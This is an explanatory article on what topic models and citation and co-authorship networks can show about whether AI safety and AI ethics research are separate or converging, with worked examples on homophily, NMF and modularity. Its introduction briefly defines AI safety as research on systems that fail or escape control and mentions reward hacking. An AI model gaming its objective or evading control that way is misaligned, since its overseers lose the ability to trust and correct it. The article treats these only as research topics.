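# What topic models and citation networks can and cannot show about research fields: the case of AI safety and AI ethics

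## What does it mean to say that a research field is siloed or converging?

Scientometrics is the quantitative study of research through its papers, author lists and reference lists. Its practitioners map whole fields, and some use those maps to argue that two communities are drifting apart or growing together. Two recent maps of research on the risks and harms of artificial intelligence (AI) seem to disagree. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reported a deep structural split between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers. Three months later, in March 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reported that the two communities' papers had grown more alike over time.

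Both can be right, because one team looked at who writes papers together and the other looked at the papers' wording. Roytburg and Miller themselves note that the split persists despite "significant thematic overlap".

### The two communities

AI safety is research on preventing advanced AI systems from failing, escaping control or causing catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more capable than people could lead to human extinction, and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats such risks as a moral priority. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned this concern into five engineering problems. They included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems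 whose work people cannot easily check. Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, no peer-reviewed conference covers AI safety alone. Papers appear at the big machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR), at workshops, on the websites of companies and institutes, and on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. AAAI, a general AI conference, ran a special track on alignment in 2026. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, started it because they thought no existing venue was the field's home.

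AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI. It grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Typical questions include whether a facial recognition system works worse for some groups than others, who is accountable for the harm, and how someone can contest an automated decision. Ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests a system's objective serves, whereas safety researchers ask how to hold the system to that objective. The two main AI ethics conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018.

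Neither AI safety nor AI ethics has a firm boundary. FAccT 2027 invites work on value alignment and on "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", but it rules out papers focused on "purely hypothetical concerns", which seems to exclude much writing about future systems. The call for the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES 2026) lists control, alignment and scalable oversight alongside fairness and bias. The Alignment Journal is more restrictive and, for now, is unlikely to review papers on the ethics, governance or societal impacts of AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. The simplest definition, research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, plainly includes work on bias and privacy, but in practice many safety researchers treat that work as marginal.

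Anyone who maps the two fields therefore has to choose where to draw the line between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count everything in the FAccT and AIES proceedings as AI ethics, except talk and workshop proposals. Roytburg and Miller sort papers by the keywords they contain. A paper on scalable oversight published at AIES would count as AI ethics under the first method but could well count as AI safety under the second.

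### What a bibliographic record holds

These maps are built from bibliographic records, which are database entries that describe papers but don't include their full text. A full record gives the title, authors, venue, year, abstract, list of references and DOI, a permanent identifier. For example, one bibliography's entry for *Scholarly network similarities* (Yan and Ding, 2012) lists two names, the title, the journal, volume 63, number 7, pages 1313 to 1326, July 2012 and a DOI.

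Many records are incomplete, so researchers fill the gaps from other sources. DBLP, a large computer science bibliography, does not supply all the abstracts, so Roytburg and Miller used three other services to find the missing ones. They ended up with abstracts for 97.7% of the papers they had taken from DBLP. In *The evolution of scientific literature as metastable knowledge states* (2022), Koneru, McCauley and colleagues used DOIs to match entries in the Web of Science, a commercial index, to entries in Semantic Scholar, a free database. They looked up missing DOIs in another service, Crossref. The set of documents a study analyses after this collecting and filtering, as fixed by its rules of inclusion, is called its corpus.

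Even a complete record doesn't show who commented on a draft, which works the authors read but didn't cite, or why they cited the ones they did. It usually leaves out the paper's argument too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for example, use "document" to mean a title and an abstract. Conversations are also missing. In December 2025, research leads from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all spoke at a two-day workshop in San Diego, one of a series listed in *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*. What they learned from one another there will appear in a database only if it leads to a joint paper or a citation.

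Conference rules also leave gaps in the record. FAccT and AIES both let authors publish only an abstract in the proceedings, so that legal scholars, for example, can still submit the full paper to a law review. AIES asks these authors to keep a link to the full text working for at least two years, after which it may break.

Preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv, are harder to handle. AIES accepts papers that are already out as preprints, and the Alignment Journal normally requires a preprint, so the same work can have two records that must be merged to avoid counting it twice. Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv partly because of this risk. They also doubted that unreviewed papers represent participation in a community, and saw no feasible way to find all the relevant ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints from the websites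 of selected organisations and researchers, but excluded blog posts because they rarely have usable metadata. Neither corpus includes forum posts, which are a large part of how alignment researchers write to each other.

### Three meanings of separation

People who call two groups siloed may mean that their members do not work together. To test this, a researcher can build a co-authorship network, a graph that links people who have written a paper together, and count the links between the two groups. Writing a paper with someone takes months and some trust, and *Co-Authorship Networks in the Digital Library Research Community* argues that it implies a much stronger social bond than citing them. But co-authorship is a narrow measure. Roytburg and Miller say that their own findings concern social and institutional separation, and do not necessarily show that ideas fail to cross between the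 groups.

A different claim is that the groups write about different things. The data for this claim are the words in titles and abstracts. A program turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, which are called embeddings when similar texts get similar lists. People who have never met can write texts that the program rates as similar.

Calling two groups siloed can also mean that neither learns from the other, and researchers usually study this with citations. A citation network links each paper to the papers in its reference list. Yan and Ding treat each paper in the network as a piece of knowledge and each link as a flow of knowledge. Citations can link researchers who have never met, or a living researcher to a dead one. Unlike co-authorship and textual similarity, citations also have a direction, so they can show that one group draws heavily on another that doesn't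 cite it.

An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Four computer scientists and four lawyers at the same university all study how to check the medical advice of chatbots. Within each department every possible pair has written a paper together, which makes six pairs on each side. Only one computer scientist has ever written with a lawyer. To compare the texts, take the crudest possible list of numbers and count three words, "audit", "error" and "chatbot", in each group's abstracts. The computer scientists use them 3, 4 and 5 times, the lawyers 4, 3 and 5 times. Cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two such lists point in the same direction, is then

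(3×4 + 4×3 + 5×5) / (√50 × √50) = 49/50 = 0.98,

where 1 would mean identical proportions. Finally, each group's papers contain 30 references to work by these eight people.

| Question | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who works with whom? | Co-authorship | 12 of 13 links (92%) stay inside a department |
| What do they write about? | Text | Cosine similarity of 0.98 |
| Who learns from whom? | Citations | Lawyers cite the computer scientists 15 times in 30; computer scientists cite the lawyers 0 times in 30 |

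The two departments write about nearly the same topics but with mostly different co-authors, and as far as citations show, only one learns from the other.

The 92% figure measures homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Whether 92% is high depends on the share expected by chance. The eight people form 28 pairs, 16 of which are between departments. If the 13 links had been placed on pairs at random, about seven would have been between departments (13 × 16/28 ≈ 7.4), but only one was. A randomised version of the data used as a benchmark in this way is called a null model. The claim that two groups are siloed is testable if it means that they have fewer links between them than a stated null model predicts.

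A field can be converging and still be siloed, because "converging" describes a change. Suppose that next year three more computer scientists each write a paper with a lawyer. Homophily drops from 92% to 75%, so the departments are converging in co-authorship. But they are still siloed, because only four of the 16 links are between departments, and about nine would be if co-authors were paired at random.

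Something similar happens in real fields. *Scale-free identity* (2024) examines research on social networks. Two subfields dominate large areas of the co-authorship network, and the works that later authors cite together form several disconnected cores, but the vocabulary is fairly coherent. *Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) compared citations with the phrases in the full text of papers from the digital library JSTOR. Communication between fields became less efficient as their citation distance grew, but the rate varied by field. Jargon divided the ecological sciences, while the social sciences were relatively integrated.

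Koneru and colleagues grouped 19,177 papers, mostly from the social sciences, once by text and once by citations, and found that the groupings only partly overlapped. Some of the mismatch arises because the citation method produced finer groups. But the model that converted the papers' text into numbers was trained on citations, which should have made the two groupings more similar.

Yan and Ding built six kinds of network among institutions in library and information science and measured the distance between each pair of networks, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The shared-topic and co-authorship networks were the furthest apart, at 0.99. That figure deserves less weight than it seems to, because it mostly reflects how rare collaboration between institutions is compared with shared topics. For 2006 to 2010, the topic network had 576,065 links and the co-authorship network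 had 785. With counts this unequal, the distance could not have been below about 0.96 even if every pair of institutions that published together had also shared a topic.

### Why the answer matters

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a contest for money and attention behind the dispute over AI safety and AI ethics, and they hope that a map of shared problems will help prevent duplicated work. But the right response for a funder depends on how the groups are separated. Two groups that write about the same problem and cite each other may need no intervention. If they don't cite each other, one may be rediscovering what the other knows, and a good survey article might help more than a joint grant. A rise in textual similarity is consistent with both cases.

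Roytburg and Miller want the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose young conference brings AI safety and AI ethics researchers together, to set up tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. Such a rule would automatically increase co-authorship between the two groups, whether or not anyone learned anything, so its success would have to be measured another way.

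The boundaries of a field matter when policymakers decide whom to consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that these boundaries help settle who counts as an expert and who gets a place in public discussion. Roytburg and Miller argue that each community now gives governments an incomplete picture, since international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophic risk. An official who hears that the two fields are converging might decide that one set of advisers is enough. That would be a mistake if the evidence is similar wording. In the invented university, the computer scientists use the lawyers' vocabulary but have never cited their work.

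## How does a topic model find topics, and how far can they be trusted?

A topic model groups documents or words into topics from patterns in the text, without being given labels in advance. Researchers can use one to compare what two groups write about across thousands of abstracts. The model produces lists of words or groups of documents, which a person then has to interpret. Researchers who map AI research mostly use latent Dirichlet allocation, non-negative matrix factorisation or BERTopic. All three depend on settings that a person picks, and one of these, the number of topics, can determine whether two fields look like one.

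### Latent Dirichlet allocation

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) is the standard source for the method, usually shortened to LDA. It rests on a made-up story about how documents come into being. In the story, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. An "alignment" topic might give a high probability to "reward" and "oversight" and almost none to "fairness". The writer of an abstract first draws a mix of topics, say 70% alignment and 30% fairness. For each word, the writer picks a topic at random according to that mix, then picks a word at random from that topic. Nobody writes like this, and the story ignores word order, but it yields a precise formula for how likely a word is to turn up in a document:

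p(word | document) = Σₖ p(word | topic k) × p(topic k | document)

The sum runs over all K topics. Suppose "audit" has a probability of 1% in the alignment topic and 5% in the fairness topic. In the abstract with the 70/30 mix, its probability is 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.022, or about one word in 45. (A Dirichlet distribution is the rule for drawing the mixes. The researcher can adjust it so that documents tend to stick to a few topics or spread over many.)

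To fit the model, the program works backwards from the words alone, searching for the topics and mixes that would make those words likely. One common technique, Gibbs sampling, begins by assigning every word in every document to a random topic. It then goes through the words repeatedly and reassigns each one, favouring topics that are already common in the same document and contain the same word elsewhere. After many passes, words that keep appearing together tend to end up in the same topic. Because the process uses random numbers, two runs on the same corpus can produce different topics. The researcher also has to choose the number of topics, K, before the program starts.

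### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from a table, X, with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entries are usually tf-idf weights, which are high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in the corpus. The simplest version multiplies the number of times the word occurs in the document (the term frequency) by ln(N/n) (the inverse document frequency), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero, since ln(1) = 0.

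The program then looks for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, such that

X ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every word. Each row of W shows how much of each topic a document contains. The program adjusts both tables to make the squared differences between X and WH as small as possible. Since neither table contains negative numbers, the program builds documents only by adding topics, which makes the topics easier to read.

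An example with six invented abstracts shows how the number of topics affects a topic model's results. Two abstracts are on AI safety, and each uses "harm" three times and "reward" twice. Two are on AI ethics, and each uses "harm" three times and "bias" twice. The last two are on speech recognition, and each uses "speech" four times. The example ignores all other words. "Harm" occurs in four of the six abstracts, so its weight in each of those is 3 × ln(6/4) = 1.22. "Reward" occurs in only two, so its weight in each is higher, 2 × ln(6/2) = 2.20, even though it appears fewer times per abstract.

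| Abstracts | harm | reward | bias | speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (safety) | 1.22 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 (ethics) | 1.22 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 (speech recognition) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.39 |

With three topics, NMF reproduces the table exactly, and safety and ethics come out as separate fields. With two topics and the same abstracts, the best solution has one topic for speech and another with weights of 1.22 for "harm", 1.10 for "reward" and 1.10 for "bias". These weights are the average of the safety and ethics rows, and all four abstracts belong to this topic equally. A researcher might well label it "AI harms" and report a single field.

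The quality of the fit can't show which number of topics is right, because adding a topic never makes the best possible fit worse. The two-topic version misses about 15% of the table's total squared weight, and the three-topic version misses nothing. In a real corpus, the error would usually keep shrinking until there were almost as many topics as documents, and that many topics would not summarize the corpus.

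### BERTopic

LDA and NMF work only from word counts. If one abstract is about "oversight" and another is about "supervision", they look unrelated unless other words connect them. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, proposed comparing embeddings instead. The method has four steps:

1. **Embedding.** A language model that has already learned from other text computes an embedding for each abstract. A popular small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces embeddings of 384 numbers.
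2. **Dimension reduction.** Another program, usually UMAP, squeezes each embedding down to a few numbers while trying to keep close neighbours close. As *The Sustainable Development Goals and Aerospace Engineering* (2022) explains, in a space with many dimensions a point's nearest neighbour is almost as far away as its farthest, so raw distances are a poor basis for grouping.
3. **Clustering.** A program such as HDBSCAN looks for regions where documents lie close together. Each dense region becomes a topic, and documents in sparse regions go into a leftover group.
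4. **Labelling.** BERTopic pools the documents in each cluster into one long text and looks for words that are frequent there but not elsewhere. A word's score is its frequency in the cluster multiplied by log(1 + A/f), where A is the average number of words per cluster and f is the word's frequency across all clusters.

BERTopic normally puts each document in a single topic, whereas LDA and NMF give it a mix of topics. With BERTopic, a paper that is half about safety and half about ethics therefore has to go into a safety topic, an ethics topic or the outliers.

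Researchers using HDBSCAN don't set the number of topics, but they do set a minimum cluster size, which has much the same effect. They can also replace HDBSCAN with a method that requires a number. *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early map of the field, used k-means to cluster more than 5,000 publications. The researchers tried 100, 200 and 400 clusters and chose 200 because it kept similar papers together without producing too many tiny groups. Two of them then sorted the 200 clusters by hand into five themes, such as "Critical Studies" and "Infrastructures", so the themes are the researchers' own.

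### The choices in a current survey

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, July 2026) is a survey that gives enough detail to follow every choice. Dönmez and Falenska wanted to find out what researchers mean by making AI behave in socially desirable ways. They took papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, and narrowed them down in stages.

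| Stage | What the researchers chose | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Source | ACL Anthology, January 2022 to 5 August 2025 | 37,260 |
| Language | Papers with an abstract in English | 34,135 |
| Search | At least two matches from seven keywords, including "moral" and "feedback" | 1,089 |
| BERTopic | 20 clusters, of which they discarded ten | 790 |
| Reading | Papers that three annotators judged to be about alignment | 497 |
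| Reading | Papers with a social focus that dealt only with text | 281 |
| NMF | Ten topics | 281 |

Dönmez and Falenska used BERTopic as a filter. They discarded clusters on subjects such as medicine, translation and code generation, so any alignment paper that BERTopic had put in one of them was lost before the annotators saw it. They kept the leftover group of 285 papers, about a quarter of the 1,089, which was the cautious choice.

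Their UMAP settings are unusual. They set the number of neighbours, which controls how much of each paper's surroundings UMAP considers, to 2 instead of the default 15. A value this low preserves very local patterns at the expense of the larger structure. They also reduced the embeddings to two dimensions instead of BERTopic's default of five. Other settings might have produced different clusters and kept different papers. The annotators read every paper that remained, so they could remove irrelevant papers but couldn't recover relevant ones that had already been filtered out.

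For the final 281 papers, the researchers switched to NMF with tf-idf weights. They counted single words and pairs of words, left out terms that occurred in only one abstract or in more than 90% of them, and assigned each paper to its strongest topic. The largest of the ten topics, with 45 papers, was bias and stereotypes. The researchers then merged some topics into broader "framings". Two topics about learning from human preferences became one framing with 75 papers, and topics on values, morals and culture became another with 66, so bias dropped to third. Both rankings are correct counts, and either could be cited to show what this literature mostly deals with.

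Dönmez and Falenska also had the annotators label what each paper was trying to align. They labeled 62 papers as being about safety and 19 as being about bias and fairness, while the nearest NMF topics had 32 and 45 papers. The counts aren't fully comparable, because a paper could have several labels but only one topic, and the bias topic also included work on truthfulness. Still, safety has more than three times as many papers as bias by the labels, but fewer by the topics. The researchers treat such mismatches as clues that authors use the same words in different senses or leave key terms out of their abstracts.

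Hand labels are imperfect too. The annotators practised on two batches of 50 papers. Their average agreement on whether a paper was about alignment (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.55 on the first batch to 0.80 on the second, after they had discussed their disagreements.

### Do people recognise the topics?

For years, researchers judged topic models by how well they predicted the words in documents set aside for testing. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether people could make sense of the topics. They fitted LDA and two related models, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and recruited online workers for two tasks.

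In the word intrusion task, workers saw five top words from a topic and one word that didn't belong, in random order, and tried to pick out the intruder. Most people can find it in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If a topic's words are unrelated, they have to guess. One LDA topic from the *Times* included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. In the topic intrusion task, workers read the start of an article and chose which of four topics had nothing to do with it.

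The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen text best but did worst on both tasks. Chang and colleagues also found that more fine-grained topics tended to be less useful to people. So a researcher who picks the number of topics by predictive accuracy may get topics that are harder to interpret. The models' topic assignments matched people's judgments best for narrow articles such as "Lindy Hop", a dance, and worst for broad ones such as "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. If the same holds for research papers, topic assignments will be least reliable for work that spans two fields, and that work matters most in an argument about whether the fields are separate.

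Human tests are slow, so developers moved to automated coherence scores. The usual one, NPMI, measures how often a topic's top words appear near each other in a large body of text, compared with chance. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation of the topics.

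Hoyle and colleagues then compared NPMI with human judgments themselves. They used topics from LDA and two neural models, trained on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics per model and at least 15 workers per topic. D-VAE, one of the neural models, had clearly the highest NPMI scores. The workers found the intruders in its topics more easily but gave LDA's topics higher ratings, and the differences were small. When two sets of topics differed significantly in NPMI, the human scores showed no matching difference in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the texts and the task. Even the best alternative score was wrong in about a fifth of cases.

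The human tests can underrate a good topic when the judges don't know the subject. Only 23% of workers found the intruder in an LDA topic that contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "kitchen", but someone who knew the *Times* would have recognised the newspaper's property listings. Similarly, a topic that combines "debate", "amplification" and "sandwiching" would look like nonsense to most people, but an alignment researcher would know them as methods of scalable oversight. The people who judge a map of AI safety therefore need to know the field.

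Experts can also be too generous when they judge topics. Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018) point out in *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora* that words are so flexible that people can nearly always find an interpretation for a group of them afterwards. The same risk arises when researchers have a language model write the topic labels, as BERTopic's software allows. A fluent label is weak evidence that the cluster is coherent. Intrusion tests provide better evidence because the person taking them can fail.

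### Does the same answer come back?

*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) takes its standards from content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories by hand. The same person should sort the texts the same way twice, different people should agree, and the categories should measure what they are supposed to measure. Researchers can test a topic model against the first two standards by running it again with small changes.

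In 2014, British universities submitted 6,638 descriptions of how their research had benefited society, as part of a national evaluation. A team from King's College London and the company Digital Science sorted them with LDA. When Hecking and Leydesdorff asked to replicate the work, Digital Science replied that generating the same model would be "practically impossible". It explained that the result depended on the code, the settings and the version of the text, that the random seed might be unknown, and that the researcher responsible had left.

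They built their own models instead. They removed 50 documents at random, then 100, and so on up to 1,000, and compared each topic's top words with those of the closest topic in the full corpus. Removing 50 documents, less than 1% of the total, could lead to very different LDA topics. The more topics they asked for, the less stable the results were. Principal component analysis, an older technique that involves no random numbers, was much more stable. In most cases its worst match with the full corpus was better than LDA's best, although LDA's topics were more coherent.

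This test probably exaggerates how much the missing documents mattered. Hecking and Leydesdorff fixed the random seed, so LDA gave identical results on an identical corpus. But when the corpus changes, the same random numbers are applied to different words, so some of the instability may be ordinary variation between runs. Comparing lists of top words is also a strict test of stability. In repeated runs with eight topics, the lists varied but the classification stayed largely the same. Broad themes therefore seem fairly stable, but the exact words and the finer topics do not.

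The standard measure of reliability can fail to detect this variation. *Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024) describes ten LDA runs on artificial data that received a perfect score even though the share of each topic within documents changed from run to run.

Topic models may also be unreliable on small sets of documents. In *Co-word Maps and Topic Modeling* (2015), Leydesdorff and Nerghes compared topic models with maps of which words occur together, using fewer than 1,000 documents. The two methods produced unrelated results from the same input. In one set of papers about research evaluation, the topic model put "peer" and "review" into different topics. Leydesdorff and Nerghes advise against using topic models to map so few documents. The alignment survey's 281 papers are well below that threshold, but Dönmez and Falenska used NMF, which Leydesdorff and Nerghes didn't test, and supplemented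 it with close reading.

*Comparison of topic extraction approaches and their results* (Velden, Boyack and colleagues, 2017), the broadest study of how such methods differ, compared eight ways of sorting the same 111,616 astronomy papers into topics. None was a topic model like LDA. Most grouped papers by their citations or shared references, and some used words and other details from the records. The number of topics ranged from 11 to 555.

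To compare two results, the team used normalised mutual information, which measures how well a paper's topic in one result predicts its topic in the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The median across pairs was 0.36. Some of this disagreement arises because the results had different numbers of topics, and such results can't match perfectly even if every small topic fits inside a large one. But the two most similar results scored only 0.63, even though both had 22 topics and used the same citation network. They differed only in the clustering algorithm.

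All eight methods kept some groups of papers together, and the 13 largest of these groups contained 23,217 papers, about 21% of the corpus. The methods drew the borders around these cores differently. Two separated research on dark energy from research on inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe, and the other six put them in one topic. Velden and colleagues don't call either choice a mistake. The two phenomena are distinct, but some physicists study a possible link between them. AI safety and AI ethics could easily be similar, each with an obvious core but with a border between them that depends on the method.

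### Why two-dimensional maps mislead

Many studies present their topics as a map on which each paper is a dot and each cluster has its own colour. A flat map can't show all the distances between embeddings correctly, so a wide gap between two clusters doesn't necessarily mean there is a deep divide between them.

Four topics that are all equally different from each other could sit at the corners of a pyramid with equal edges in three dimensions, but they can't all be equally far apart on a page. However the four dots are placed, the largest distance between any two is at least 1.41 times the smallest. If the dots form a square, topics that share a side look more closely related than topics at opposite corners, although the data contain no such difference. The distortion is far worse with thousands of embeddings that each have 384 dimensions.

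A program that draws a map must therefore distort some distances to preserve others. UMAP mainly keeps near neighbours together, so the width of a gap between clusters may mean very little. The map's appearance also depends on the settings. The minimum distance between points controls how tightly the dots can pack, and setting a low number of neighbours tends to break the map into small islands. Maps of networks have similar limits. Velden and colleagues warn that their own diagrams show one of many equally plausible layouts, and that whether a topic sits on the left or the right has no significance. They tell readers to look at which topics are linked and how strongly. Leydesdorff and Nerghes also caution against resting an argument on visualisations alone.

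Sometimes the distortion affects the clusters as well as the picture. In the alignment survey, BERTopic formed its clusters after UMAP had reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, so papers that UMAP wrongly pushed together or pulled apart could end up in the wrong cluster.

A researcher who suspects a real gap between safety and ethics papers can test for it without a map. For each safety paper, the researcher finds the ten papers whose original embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it and counts how many are ethics papers. The researcher then shuffles the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, as a null model, and repeats the count. If the real count is far below the shuffled one, the two groups differ in their wording.

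### What a topic model can support

Topic models are useful for exploring a corpus that is too large to read. They can reveal a theme that nobody thought to search for, or show that one word has several uses, as in the alignment survey. They can also support counts, such as how many papers deal with jailbreaks, if the researcher states the settings and someone reads a sample from each topic. A count is more convincing if it hardly changes when the researcher uses another random seed, drops some documents or sets a slightly higher number of topics.

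Topic models are less reliable for finding the boundaries between fields. The US National Science Foundation once used a model with 1,000 topics to organise 170,000 research grants. According to an evaluation that Hecking and Leydesdorff cite, the model implied that 89% of the awards from the foundation's social and behavioural sciences directorate were interdisciplinary. Leydesdorff and Nerghes asked whether the model had created this effect by mixing the vocabularies of different disciplines. It is impossible to tell from the topics alone, and the same doubt applies to a topic that contains both safety and ethics papers. The papers might share a research problem, or they might share only a word such as "harm" and have been grouped together because the model was allowed too few topics.

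## How does a network reveal separate communities?

A network is built from recorded events, such as citations or joint papers, whereas a topic model infers from wording that two papers belong together. The researcher checks whether links within groups of papers or authors outnumber links between groups by more than chance would produce. The answer depends on which links the researcher includes and, even more, on how the researcher defines chance.

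### Four kinds of link

Suppose a safety paper and an ethics paper, both from 2026, each cite the same two older papers. Direct citation links each new paper to each old one, giving four links. Bibliographic coupling, a measure from the 1960s, links the two new papers because they share references. Co-citation, which Henry Small and Irina Marshakova proposed in 1973, links the two old papers because later papers cite them together. Co-authorship links the people who wrote each paper to each other, regardless of what the paper cites.

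| Link | What it records | When it appears | Does it change later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | One paper lists another as a reference | When the citing paper comes out | No |
| Bibliographic coupling | Two papers share references | As soon as both are out | No |
| Co-citation | Later papers cite two papers together | When a later paper first cites both | Yes, with each new citing paper |
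| Co-authorship | Two people wrote a paper together | When their first joint paper comes out | It strengthens if they write more |

*A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) notes that co-citation leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet, so a co-citation map of a young field like AI safety is always somewhat out of date. Coupling includes new papers at once, but *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) points out that a dying field stays unchanged in a coupling network, while it gradually disappears from a co-citation network. Co-authorship networks that pool many years also keep old links, so two people who last wrote together in 2015 are still connected.

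The best type of link depends on the purpose. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, assumed that a paper with at least 100 references covers one topic thoroughly, so a good map should put most of its references in a few clusters. Direct citation did best on this test. They still regard bibliographic coupling as the way to see what scientists are working on now, and direct citation as the long-term record. *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications* (2024) tested how well each method finds the papers that belong in a systematic review. Co-citation did better than direct citation and bibliographic coupling, and a combination of all three did better still. But a study of one-sided borrowing between fields needs direct citation, because it is the only one of the three that records which paper cites the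 other.

### Homophily needs a baseline

In a network of six researchers, A, B and C have all written papers with one another, and so have D, E and F. The only link between the two trios is a paper by C and D. A drawing of the network shows two triangles joined by a single line. Six of the seven links are within a trio, so the network's homophily is 6/7, or about 0.86.

Some links would fall within groups by chance, so that number should be compared with a baseline. The seven links have 14 ends, and each trio has seven of them (two each for A and B, three for C). If the ends paired up at random, a group with a share *a* of the ends would have about *a*² of all the links within it. Two groups with half the ends each would therefore score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 by chance.

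The homophily expected by chance rises when one group is more active than the other. If one group has 90% of the link ends, random mixing would produce a homophily of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The same value would suggest a divide if the two groups were equally active.

The assortativity coefficient, which Newman (2003) defined in *Mixing patterns in networks*, has the baseline built in:

r = (homophily − chance) / (1 − chance)

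The coefficient r is 0 for random mixing and 1 when every link stays inside a group. For the two triangles, r = (0.86 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.71. Newman calculated 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992, and 0.59 for American college football teams, which play mostly within their own conference.

The coefficient r is an average, so it can hide local differences. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five networks, each with 40 nodes and 160 links, that all have r = 0 but different local mixing patterns. For example, safety and ethics researchers who study language models could mix freely while the rest of the two communities rarely mixed.

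### Modularity

Modularity, which Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced, makes the same comparison group by group and adds up the results:

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

L is the number of links in the network, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the number of link ends that belong to the group's members. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the group. The squared term is the share expected if everyone kept their own number of links but had random partners. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, so Q is about 0.36.

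Modularity, Q, is homophily minus its chance value, here 0.86 − 0.5 = 0.36. With two equally active groups, Q can't exceed 0.5 even if no link crosses between them. With m equally active groups, the maximum is 1 − 1/m, or 0.95 for 20 groups. A modularity of 0.4 therefore indicates near-total separation between two groups but much weaker separation among 20.

### Brokers

Two groups with few links between them may depend on a handful of people to connect them. Researchers look for these brokers using betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths (those with the fewest steps) between other people.

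In the example, every route from one trio to the other runs through C and D. Members of different trios are on average 2.3 steps apart, compared with one step for members of the same trio. If C left, the trios would no longer be connected. But a single paper by A and E would create a second route, so one missing record can change who looks indispensable.

People with many co-authors also tend to lie on many shortest paths, whatever group they belong to. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues, 2025) found that centrality was highly correlated with the number of collaborators in a network of US computer science faculty. Brokerage, like homophily, therefore needs a baseline. Roytburg and Miller report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, only slightly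 more than the 53% found when the labels are random.

### Two ways to simulate chance

Brokerage and many other measures have no simple formula for the value expected by chance, so researchers randomise the real network, often 1,000 times, and recalculate the measure each time. The two standard null models randomise different features of the network.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it randomises |
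|---|---|---|
| Shuffling labels | Every link, and the number of people in each group | Who belongs to which group |
| Rewiring links | Each person's group and number of links | Who has a link with whom |

Shuffling the labels can split the six researchers into two trios in ten ways. One split has six internal links, four have three and five have two, so the average is 2.8 out of seven, or 0.4. (The formula gave 0.5 because it in effect lets people pair with themselves, which makes a negligible difference in a network of thousands.) The real split comes up by chance one time in ten, so with only six people it would fail the usual 5% test of significance, even though only one link joins the trios. In a large network, by contrast, even a slight tendency to link within groups can be highly significant. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection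 in networks*, warn that a low p-value doesn't indicate a strong relationship. A study should therefore report the size of the difference from chance as well as its significance.

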